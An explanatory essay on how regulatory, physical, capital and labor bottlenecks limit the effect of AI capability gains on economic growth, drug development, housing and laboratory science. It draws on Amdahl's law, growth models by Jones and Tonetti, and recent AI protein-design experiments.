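# Which societal bottlenecks absorb gains in machine intelligence and which give way

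## What counts as a bottleneck, and what it means for one to give way

More capable AI changes medicine, housing or energy only as fast as the slowest necessary step between an idea and its use allows. By late 2026 the early steps were moving very fast. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check an argument step by step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians confirmed every step a day later with several checking programs. Software has changed about as much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models which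 could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier now wrote most of the code at the major AI companies.

Medicines and houses still take about as long to arrive as they used to. Amodei estimated that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. An average single-family house in the United States took 8.8 months from permit to completion in 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders (2026), which uses Census data. In 2014 it took around seven months, as Zhao (2015) reported from the same survey in *How Long Does It Take to Build a Single-Family Home?*. Apartment buildings have slowed more, from 12 months in 2013 to 18.9 in 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Shorter Apartment Construction Time in 2025* (2026). These figures show that a decade of better software did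 not visibly shorten these waits, but they predate the strongest models, so they can't show that those models failed to help.

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, described the same mismatch in daily life. Most people now use AI every day, but they still commute, sit at a computer and collect a paycheck much as before. Productivity growth has been decent but not amazing.

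A bottleneck is a necessary step that improves more slowly than the steps around it and so limits the pace of the whole process. It absorbs gains made elsewhere. For example, if a company designs drug candidates ten times faster but its trials take just as long, it gets its medicines only a little sooner. A bottleneck gives way when someone shortens, replaces, removes or bypasses it, and the gains then pass through. A slow step isn't a bottleneck while it runs alongside a slower one, but it can become one when the slower step gives way.

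Each step also has a minimum time, the shortest it can take however much intelligence and money people apply to it. The gap between the minimum and the actual time is the part worth arguing about, and for most steps nobody knows precisely how large it is.

### Intelligence as one input among several

In October 2024, two years before the Riemann proof, Amodei asked in *Machines of Loving Grace* what would limit "powerful AI". By this he meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. It would have no body, but it could direct people, robots and laboratory equipment.

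Amodei rejected the idea that such a system would change the world in seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He found it equally implausible that data and social factors already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He could think of hundreds of problems, some of them social, on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress.

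Amodei borrowed an idea from economics to find a middle ground between these positions. The marginal return to labor, land or capital is what one more unit adds while everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring another pilot. Amodei proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

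Sometimes it helps a great deal. Biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, and on Amodei's account it took them another 25 years to realize that they could turn it into a general tool for editing genes. He takes this as a discovery that waited for someone to make a connection. (That is probably too generous to cleverness, since some of those years went on experiments that established what CRISPR does in bacteria. But it is hard to believe that all of them did.)

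For the cases where being smarter helps less, Amodei offered a list of limiting factors, which he called a guess:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed. Hardware, materials science and communication with people take time too, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Smarter physicists would be stuck in the same place, unless they could get a bigger accelerator built sooner.
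- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power buys only slightly longer predictions.
- Constraints from humans. These include legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the behavior of governments. Amodei's examples of technologies that work well and that regulation or misplaced fear has held back are nuclear power, supersonic flight and "even elevators".
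- Physical laws. Nothing outruns light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter before they become unreliable, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy.

Amodei doesn't regard most of this list as permanent. He expects intelligence to be "initially heavily bottlenecked by the other factors of production" but increasingly to route around them over time, even if they never disappear completely. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. AI might help build the bigger accelerator, improve the trial system, or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He treats only physical laws as absolute. In biology, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He is very skeptical of a century's progress in a single year, because experiments have to build on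 one another and some will fail.

Most of the disagreement is about this claim, and Amodei supported it mainly with routes that intelligence could take. The historical record is less encouraging. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, pointed to Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending has fallen for decades while scientific tools became vastly more powerful. If capability alone removed the other constraints, that number should have risen. Teslo, who works on clinical trial policy, also noted that the decline seems to have eased in the last decade. This was partly due to better genetic evidence and partly to a shift toward cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less. Still, Eroom's law describes what a roughly fixed number of scientists did with better tools, which is weak evidence about what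 millions of additional scientists would do.

A rival explanation of the puzzle involves no bottleneck. Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who conjectured that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because past some point the ball is nearly a sphere and further work barely shows. If so, there is little gain for a bottleneck to absorb. Lifting a suspected bottleneck should improve results sharply if it is to blame, but do little if intelligence has saturated.

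The Riemann proof is evidence against saturation in mathematics, but mathematics needs no new measurements and a computer can check the answers. Chollet's conjecture seems more plausible for tasks such as forecasting elections, where much of the error may be irreducible. Smith thinks machine intelligence could raise output a lot even if no single system thinks far better than a thoughtful person, because people can build more of it. They can also apply it to more data than a human could hold in mind, such as sensor readings from every stage of a refinery. A gain in machine intelligence therefore includes more systems and faster ones, as well as cleverer ones.

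Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful AI would probably help to create still more powerful AI, but guessed in a footnote that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine. The footnote's main point was that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what AI's abilities bring about in the world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This updates his account of what AI can do, but leaves open whether other factors will limit its effects on the world.

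A capability takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An economic takeoff is the period in which AI raises output growth far above its historical rate. Bottlenecks that have not given way can delay or shrink an economic takeoff even after a capability takeoff has begun.

In February 2026 Amodei described something like this gap to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He saw one fast exponential in the models' capability and another, downstream of it, in diffusion, the spread of a working technology into actual use. He thought the economy might grow 10 to 20 percent a year, but did not believe it would grow 300 percent.

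### What sets the wait

Amodei's headings group constraints that respond very differently to efforts to speed them up. His "speed of the outside world" heading includes both cells, which nobody can hurry with money or votes, and existing software, which programmers can rewrite. For forecasting, it is more useful to sort constraints by whether the delay depends on nature, on money and equipment, or on people's decisions.

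Some delays are natural because the process itself takes time. Researchers who want to know whether a drug slows aging may have to watch people for decades. Machine intelligence can't shorten those decades, but it might help them find an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome, which they could measure instead of waiting. Intrinsic complexity is also a natural bottleneck, although it is strictly a limit and not a delay, because waiting longer doesn't make a chaotic system predictable.

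Money and equipment are the bottleneck when people know what to build but haven't yet paid for it or finished it. Spending shortens the wait, but with a lag and at some risk. Amodei told Patel that data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to commit to computing capacity long before it knows its revenue, and that if it bought a trillion dollars' worth for the end of 2027 and revenue came to 800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Amodei expects powerful AI within a couple of years, but he buys less capacity than that belief would seem to justify because being a year off would be ruinous.

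When the means exist but someone still has to approve their use, the length of the wait depends on people's decisions. These waits could in principle end in an afternoon, but some last for decades. They occur even with software that takes minutes to install. Amodei's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which individual developers and startups adopt many months before large companies do. Large companies have to put it through legal, security and compliance reviews, and their leaders have to explain the expense to managers two levels down.

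Many real delays combine the three. A new power line needs towers and cable, which money can buy, and consent from regulators and landowners along the route. Teslo wrote that the scientists who saved an infant known as "baby KJ" with a custom gene-editing therapy know enough to treat the next child but still can't easily do it, because manufacturing costs too much. Regulatory requirements account for part of that cost, so what looks like a shortage of money is partly the result of decisions about regulation.

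Repealing a rule does not always remove the bottleneck. A government could stop requiring clinical trials, but that would not supply the evidence trials produce about human bodies, which nobody can get by reasoning.

The sorting can be hard, as it is for home building. The National Association of Home Builders' *Single-Family Homes Are Built Faster in 2024* (2025) attributes most of the nearly two months added to building times since 2015 to stricter regulation, higher mortgage rates and a shortage of skilled labor. Builders have an interest in blaming regulation, so that part deserves some caution, but the association does not list nature among the causes.

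### Four questions to put to a constraint

Whether a constraint will absorb a gain in machine intelligence or give way depends largely on how much of the time it takes is spent thinking, the least time it could take, who can lift it, and whether anyone has lifted it before.

The share of a job spent on thinking limits how much time intelligence can save directly. In the simplest model, if thinking takes one month of a ten-month job, instant thinking saves one month. Pro Builder's *Build Times Speed Up* divides the 8.8 months for a house in 2025 into about 1.4 months between the permit and the start of work and 7.4 months of construction. This total starts when the builder has the permit, so it does not include any time an AI might save by drawing up perfect plans in a second. An AI that scheduled crews and deliveries better might cut the total by some weeks.

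Nobody can look up the minimum time a step needs, but it can't be longer than the fastest comparable case took. American builders finished the average apartment building in 12 months in 2013. Unless the buildings have become much harder to build, most of the seven months added since then aren't physically necessary. Differences within a single year are weaker evidence of the same thing. Houses built for sale took 7.4 months in 2025 and custom homes took 14.3, but some of that difference must come from owners who want unusual things.

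It matters who can lift a constraint, because the people who have the intelligence often lack the power to shorten the wait. A builder can reorganize a building site but can't rewrite a zoning code. Teslo calls housing a question of political will, since the technology to build better has existed for decades. Over dinner, an employee of an AI lab replied that AI would soon be persuasive enough to solve the political problem. Teslo wasn't convinced. They were at least disagreeing about the right question, which is whether AI can change decisions. Neither thought that better building technology would be enough.

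Precedent is the best evidence that a wait can shrink. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months instead of the usual most of a decade, and Amodei thinks that about two months would arguably have been enough. So not every medicine has to wait years. But this precedent may not apply to every drug, because those vaccines worked very well and arrived in an emergency. A drug that extends life by a few weeks needs a large trial just to show that it works.

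After approval, vaccines still had to be distributed. Amodei told Patel that getting the COVID vaccines to everyone took a year and a half. The polio vaccine has existed for more than half a century, and health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the most remote places.

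## How much a process speeds up when only some of its steps do

The basic arithmetic of bottlenecks comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the gain from speeding up one part of a computation is limited by how much of the time that part was taking. By what engineers call Amdahl's law, if the part that takes a fraction p of the running time becomes k times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole computation runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times as fast.

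Suppose a project lasts twelve months and AI can do the steps that fill four of them. If AI does them ten times faster, the project takes 8.4 months, which is 1.43 times as fast. Even if they become instant, the other eight months remain, so the project can go at most 1.5 times as fast. To finish ten times as fast, AI would have to take over steps that fill at least 90 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, eliminating the 1.4 months between permit and groundbreaking on an average American house would make the project only 1.19 times as fast.

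Amdahl's law is arithmetically true, but it applies only if the slow steps take as long as before and nobody drops or rearranges them. People can often speed up these steps or reorganize the work. A laboratory that no longer pays for data analysis can hire another technician, and a company whose programmers have nothing left to program can give them other work. The maximum overall speedup therefore depends a lot on how the freed money and people are used.

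### Spending the savings on the slow steps

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, built a model of research that allows for the freed money. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) treats research as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. In the model, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks machines do, how productive they are at them, and the bottleneck parameter θ.

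θ sets how the tasks combine. Jones takes the rate of progress to be an average of what researchers and machines get done on each task, and θ picks the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and a huge gain on one task pulls the whole up with it. As θ falls, the smallest numbers count for more. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which is also the one behind Amdahl's law. For example, take two equally important tasks that both start at 1 and make one of them infinitely productive. The ordinary average goes to infinity, but the harmonic average only goes to 2.

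Labor takes about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones often sets the machine share at one third. With θ = −1, research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive at every task they now do.

Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.5 times when a third of a process becomes instant, but the speedup is larger if the money saved is spent on the remaining steps. Suppose a twelve-month project costs $3 million, with $1 million spent on machines that account for four months and $2 million on people who account for eight. If the machine tasks become free and instant, eight months of work remain. The laboratory can now spend all $3 million on people, so it increases its staff by half and finishes in five months and ten days. The total speedup is 1.5 times 1.5, or 2.25.

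A third of research spending goes on things other than labor, but much of that is buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. In the model, if AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence raises the rate of progress by a factor of 1.44. The ceiling rises to 4 if AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks people do now, and to 225 if it takes over 90 percent. Jones's ceilings are shown below next to those from Amdahl's law, which apply when the savings can't speed up the remaining work.

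| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of the original work left | Ceiling if savings buy more of the slow work | Ceiling if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All of the machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |

The gap between the two ceilings grows from small when AI does little of the work to very large when it does nearly all of it. The model's largest figure therefore depends most on whether money can buy more of the work AI doesn't do.

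Money can often do that when the remaining work is labor, but not when it is a fixed wait. If the last eight months of the project are spent waiting for mice to age, hiring more people won't shorten them. The laboratory could keep 50% more mice and test more treatments at the same time. Jones measures progress per dollar, not the length of any one project, so he would count this as a gain. But it helps only when the experiments don't depend on each other. When each has to wait for the result of the last, as Amodei expects of much of biology, the ceiling is closer to the one in the last column.

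Jones also asks what it would take to speed up research tenfold, which he uses as a definition of transformative AI. With θ = −1, this is impossible until AI takes over roughly half of human research tasks, however good it is at them. If AI does 60 percent of the human tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 percent about 10 times is enough. Jones concludes that Amodei's "powerful AI", with its millions of cheap geniuses, wouldn't speed up a field tenfold if more than half of the field's human tasks can't be done on a computer.

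Taking over more tasks isn't enough by itself either. If machines do half of all tasks, account for a third of the spending, and then take over the rest at their present productivity, progress increases by a factor of 2.25. But if the machines were only barely worth using in the first place, giving them the remaining tasks gains nothing, because they cost as much as the people they replace.

(All of these multiples describe the moment just after the improvement. If each discovery makes the next one harder, as Jones thinks the evidence suggests for both economic growth and computer chips, some of the acceleration wears off.)

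Returns diminish well before the speedup reaches any ceiling. With machines at a third of spending and θ = −1, making them 10 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of 1.68, and making them 100 times as productive speeds it up by a factor of 2.04. No further increase in their productivity could raise that factor above 2.25.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, describe the same flattening for the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They split production into an intelligence sector and a physical sector that depend on each other. AI can grow at the speed of computing, but physical capital and human labor can't, so each further unit of intelligence adds less to output. In their model, AI could improve forever and still run short of things to act on, a shortage that more trucks, laboratories and workers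 would relieve. Chollet, by contrast, conjectures that intelligence itself has little room left to improve.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The ceilings are sensitive to θ. If machines that account for a third of spending become infinitely productive, Jones's formula gives a ceiling of 3.4 at θ = −1/2, 2.25 at θ = −1 and 1.8 at θ = −2. If AI also does 90 percent of the human tasks, the ceiling is about 3,400 at θ = −1/2 and about 58 at θ = −2.

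The best direct estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who compared inputs and results in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that θ was below zero in apparently every field and about −1 in the median one. That is decent evidence that research has bottlenecks, but the inputs that varied were people, not machines, so it is much weaker evidence of what happens when one kind of task becomes nearly effortless. Bottlenecks between tasks could be stronger than bottlenecks between people, because a team can partly make up for a weak colleague but not for an experiment that was never run. They could also be weaker, if easier analysis lets researchers pick better experiments and so run fewer of them.

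Jones offers a less formal test, looking for research tasks that have already improved enormously and checking whether progress exploded. Microscopes and telescopes, for example, improved on human eyesight almost without limit. Jones's computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime to invert by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, radically improved one important part of drug design but did not speed up the whole process very much.

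These cases make it hard to believe that θ is above zero. They are less useful for choosing between −1 and −3. The questions that economists and biologists work on may have become harder over the same decades, which would hold down measured progress even if the bottlenecks were mild.

### From one field to the whole economy

A second round of averaging takes place across fields. Research in one field produces better solar cells or a better drug, but living standards depend on many fields together, and Jones expects the slow ones to weigh most in this average too. He calls this the "double bottleneck". In health, for example, people depend on many organs, and the failure of any one can kill them. Someone saved from cancer by a new drug can still develop heart failure or dementia.

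Economists have known a version of this since 1967, when William Baumol described the effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose factories need ever fewer workers per car, while an hour of nursing still requires an hour of a nurse's time. Hospitals have to raise wages to keep nurses from leaving for better-paid work, so care becomes more expensive relative to cars and takes up a growing share of spending. As spending shifts toward the slowest-growing essential sectors, the economy's growth rate drifts toward theirs.

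Computers have already followed this pattern. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti report that the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds around 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it while using far more.

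Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Since σ = 1/(1 − θ), Benjamin Jones's θ of −1 is a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, or a θ of about −2.3, which means considerably stronger bottlenecks. They base this on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between separate tasks must be lower.

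On this basis, perfecting a single sector raises GDP only a little. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, and making everything it does infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ were 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if σ were 0.3. AI that did all cognitive labor, about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity would raise output by only 18 percent. That last figure depends heavily on σ, however. The gain becomes 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and output more than triples at σ = 0.75.

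The calculation also treats cognitive tasks as free without reassigning the people who used to do them. Damon Binder raises this point in his reply to weak-link models. Suppose AI can do everything except one task in twenty. The people who did the other nineteen can move to the last task, and if all of them do, it gets twenty times the labor it had before.

The gain depends enormously on whether workers can move to the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose people do every task in an economy, and AI then takes over 95 percent of them with infinite productivity. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, output rises 3.6 times when no workers move to the remaining tasks and about 72 times when they all do. If they all move, output rises twentyfold even when tasks can't substitute for each other at all. An economy can therefore be transformed while 5 percent of its tasks still need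 people, so the existence of a few such jobs isn't enough to show that growth must be modest.

Binder's argument holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining work and that work mainly needs people. A laid-off accountant can't do an electrician's work right away, but might be able to after a year or two of training. The bigger problem is that the remaining work also needs equipment. If all the freed workers in Jones and Tonetti's cognitive-labor case switched to physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in output would rise from a little under 20 percent to about 48 percent. It would rise no further because twice as many physical workers would be sharing the same machines and buildings, which would make capital the bottleneck. Capital can grow too, but more slowly than software.

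### Seventy years of automation

Binder's reply applies to Jones and Tonetti's one-off calculations but not to their account of history or their forecasts, because those let labor move between tasks. In them, either labor or capital can do each task, and firms switch a task to machines once machines do it more cheaply.

Jones and Tonetti use a model to estimate what would have happened if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already had. Total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that more labor and capital don't account for, averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that at least 87 percent of that growth would have disappeared without new automation. Improving machines at a fixed set of tasks soon adds little to growth, because those tasks become so cheap that further improvement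 saves almost nothing. Most of the growth came from moving more tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

This fits Benjamin Jones's finding that automating many tasks matters more than having machines do a few tasks extremely well. But the number rests on an unusual measurement, because no official statistics record what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. On these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent by 2023, taking over just under 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

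If the chatbot overstated that pace by a factor of two, sources other than automation could explain up to 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of annual growth. The result also depends on the assumed elasticity. At σ = 0.1, the share of growth lost without automation is 57 percent. At σ = 0.5 it is 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen. It seems safe to say that spreading machines to new tasks was important, but the estimate that it accounted for 87 percent of growth is much less certain.

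The lists also leave out steps that redesign has eliminated. In the instructions they published for the car industry, Jones and Tonetti asked only for tasks that carmakers performed in 1950 and still perform today. A step eliminated in 1970 therefore never makes the list, although eliminating a step is one of the best ways to deal with a bottleneck. The lists do allow for new ways of doing an old task, such as tilling a field by hand, then with an ox, then with a satellite-guided tractor, but not for farmers who stop tilling. Redesign doesn't always reduce the number of tasks, however. Benjamin Jones, citing the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, notes that new tools can also create new work for people.

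### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop for their forecasts. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti then run the model at two speeds.

In the slow scenario, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with no acceleration. For about 75 years, the results look the same whether machines can eventually do every task or people always have to do 3 percent of them.

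The fast scenario assumes that machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people across the whole economy, as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, at which point the equations stop describing a possible economy. If people still have to do a few tasks, income never becomes infinite, and growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, which is the rate, chosen by introspection, at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at tasks.

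The scenarios differ in how strongly each round of the loop feeds the next. Jones and Tonetti summarize this strength in a single number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. They estimate 0.95 for American business as a whole and 2.06 for the computer industry. Given how they measured automation, 0.95 is too close to 1 to tell whether growth in the slow scenario would eventually explode. The prediction that nothing dramatic happens for decades is probably more reliable, since growth accelerates very gradually when the number is near 1.

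These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper, and a newer one followed in May. The slow scenario barely changed in Jones's slides for a talk called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where growth reaches 3.0 percent instead of 2.9 at the last marked point. The fast scenario changed more. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, cites 13 percent growth by 2040 and a σ of 0.2. Growth is higher even though the assumed bottlenecks are stronger, so σ alone does not set the timing.

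The historical record supports the slow scenario. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work, points out that desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at around 2 percent a year, as it did through electrification and the internet. In the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

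Bayesian Investor mainly disputes whether that will take decades. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he thinks general-purpose robots will match typical human workers around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that they think people will keep for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. He also argues that historical data can't settle the disagreement, because AI that learns across tasks is only about a decade old and Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023.

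That last point is a good one, because the steady rate of 2 percent of tasks newly automated each year comes from an era when engineers had to build a different machine for nearly every job. If one system can learn most jobs, the rate could jump. Jones and Tonetti's scenarios show how much that would matter, since they use the same σ and differ mainly in how fast machines improve. The argument for the date is weaker. Bayesian Investor bases it partly on a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which the evaluator METR measured largely on software, and extends that trend to physical work. Even if a capable robot exists by 2030, manufacturers will still have to build enough of them to matter.

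Dominic Coey raises a different objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas come from a single stock and improve machines at every task in fixed proportion. Real inventors go where the money is, and when one task holds up everything else, solving it pays extremely well. Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and allowing for people and machines that do a bottleneck task together, so that better machines make the remaining workers more productive. (He notes as well that the model has no separate loop for AI improving AI.)

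Inventors had the same incentive to automate bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate of automation includes whatever they achieved by targeting them. Coey's objection would change the forecast much only if AI made bottlenecks easier to automate than they used to be, not just more profitable to automate. AI might well do this for tasks that consist mostly of thinking or skilled handiwork. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

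Even if the optimists are right and human labor stops limiting growth, Bayesian Investor expects other limits after 2030, mainly from things like energy, and Conversable Economist adds that AI won't create more land. None of these models includes a step that nobody performs. In each of them, people or machines do every task, and more people or better machines get more of it done. A five-year wait to see whether a cancer returns isn't such a task, so even the fast scenario, with every task automated, is little help in predicting how soon a treatment tested this way would reach patients.

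## Experiments that take physical or biological time

Laboratory scientists spend much of a project waiting for something to grow, react or wear out. Thinking harder can't always replace the wait, because the answer may not be in any existing data. If two explanations fit every measurement so far, a smarter scientist may think of an experiment to tell them apart, but someone still has to run it.

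Protein design shows how much even very capable AI can't yet work out in advance. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, which is how many medicines work. Claude ran specialist design software, refined the candidates over several cycles and kept the ones it expected to bind. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs that had passed this screening. Nearly three quarters failed, but 354 bound, with at least one success for 14 of the targets. The companies couldn't confirm binding for any of the 90 designs for the last target, a large bacterial protein with a smooth surface.

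### The laboratory cycle

In most experimental projects, researchers design something, make it, test it, and learn from the result before they design again. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how long each step takes and where AI saves time.

| Step | Example | Usual time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Designing proteins to bind a target | Weeks or months | 24 to 48 hours |
| Make and test | Producing the proteins and measuring whether they bind | Weeks | Weeks |
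| Test | Running a chemical sample through an instrument | 2 to 10 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Learn | Working out the sample's identity and purity from the raw data | 30 to 60 minutes | About 25 minutes |

Most of the saving is in design. If design used to take six weeks and the laboratory work took four, cutting design to two days would shorten the first round from ten weeks to a little over four. Making design instant would then save only two more days.

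The time saved on analysis is harder to judge. Anthropic notes that a contract laboratory's report on the chemical sample arrived four days after the first measurement, while Claude needed less than half an hour. But the laboratory took a follow-up measurement on the third day, and it recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing per spectrum for one of the two instruments. The sample seems to have spent most of the delay in a queue, so a second technician might have helped as much as Claude did.

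In a self-driving laboratory, robots run the experiments and software chooses the next one. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built one around the 2025 model GPT-5, as Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They used it to try to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients. Robots prepared the mixtures, let them react and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

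Mistakes in such a laboratory can do more harm than mistakes on a computer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. Ginkgo's software therefore checked every design before the robots ran it, and only two of 480 plates turned out to have fundamental flaws.

The project went through six rounds in six months. The mixtures usually reacted for 20 hours, so the chemistry needed only about five days in total if the robots could incubate a whole round at once. Much of the remaining time presumably went to work by Ginkgo's staff, who reformulated ingredients that the robots were dispensing unevenly, bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested, and improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. The last three rounds took only two months, which suggests that the project could have gone much faster.

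### Predicting a result instead of measuring it

AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, is the best-known case of prediction replacing measurement. Working out a protein's shape by experiment could take months or years, while AlphaFold could often predict it accurately within hours. It could do this because DeepMind had trained it on more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had spent half a century determining.

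Drug development did not speed up nearly as much, because it requires knowing more than a protein's shape. For a cancer drug, Jones writes, researchers also have to identify the mutation that drives the tumor and learn how chemical changes to the protein alter its activity. They then have to find a compound that disrupts the process with few side effects and test it in cells, animals and people. *ProCyon* (Queen, Calef and Zitnik, 2024) described predicting a protein's biological role from its sequence or structure as still an open challenge. One likely reason is that biologists have no equally large and tidy collection of measurements of what proteins do.

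Designing new proteins has moved faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models had used reasoning and code to design proteins, with evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026). Anthropic reported 22 to 35 percent, depending on the setup, and put the typical figure at 10 to 15 percent. These rates don't show which company's models are better, because some targets are much harder than others; in Anthropic's test, the rate ranged from 0 to 90 percent by target.

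Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, stresses that Claude succeeded by running specialist models that protein designers already use every day. Its prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) also gave it the practical know-how of experienced designers. Horsman thinks a good laboratory could have done the same work a couple of years earlier, and that the real change is that people without years of training may now be able to do it.

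A higher success rate reduces the number of tests more than the time they take. If each protein design has an independent 11 percent chance of binding, a laboratory has to test 26 designs to be 95 percent sure of at least one success. At 35 percent, it has to test only 7. But the laboratory can make and test 26 proteins side by side in about the same number of weeks as 7, so better prediction saves weeks only when it reduces the number of rounds needed.

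Simulation can also direct researchers to experiments they might not have tried. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes how researchers used Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity, to simulate deleting genes and find possible treatment targets for a heart muscle disease. Laboratory experiments then supported those targets. But good results on a computer are weak evidence by themselves. OpenAI, describing a protein model it used in work with the company Retro Biosciences, called computer-only tests "often of limited value" because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

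When AI makes candidates easy to generate, laboratory testing can become more of a bottleneck. Google DeepMind told 404 Media that GNoME, its system for predicting new materials, had produced orders of magnitude more candidates than were previously known, and that scientists around the world had made hundreds of them. That leaves the great majority untested. Horsman similarly expects that once anyone can generate 10,000 plausible protein binders, the hard part will be deciding which to test and judging which results will carry over to the human body.

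### Running more experiments, day and night

Over six months, Ginkgo's robots tested about 36,000 mixtures on plastic plates. Each plate held four copies each of 78 mixtures, and the largest round used 146 plates. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published mixture.

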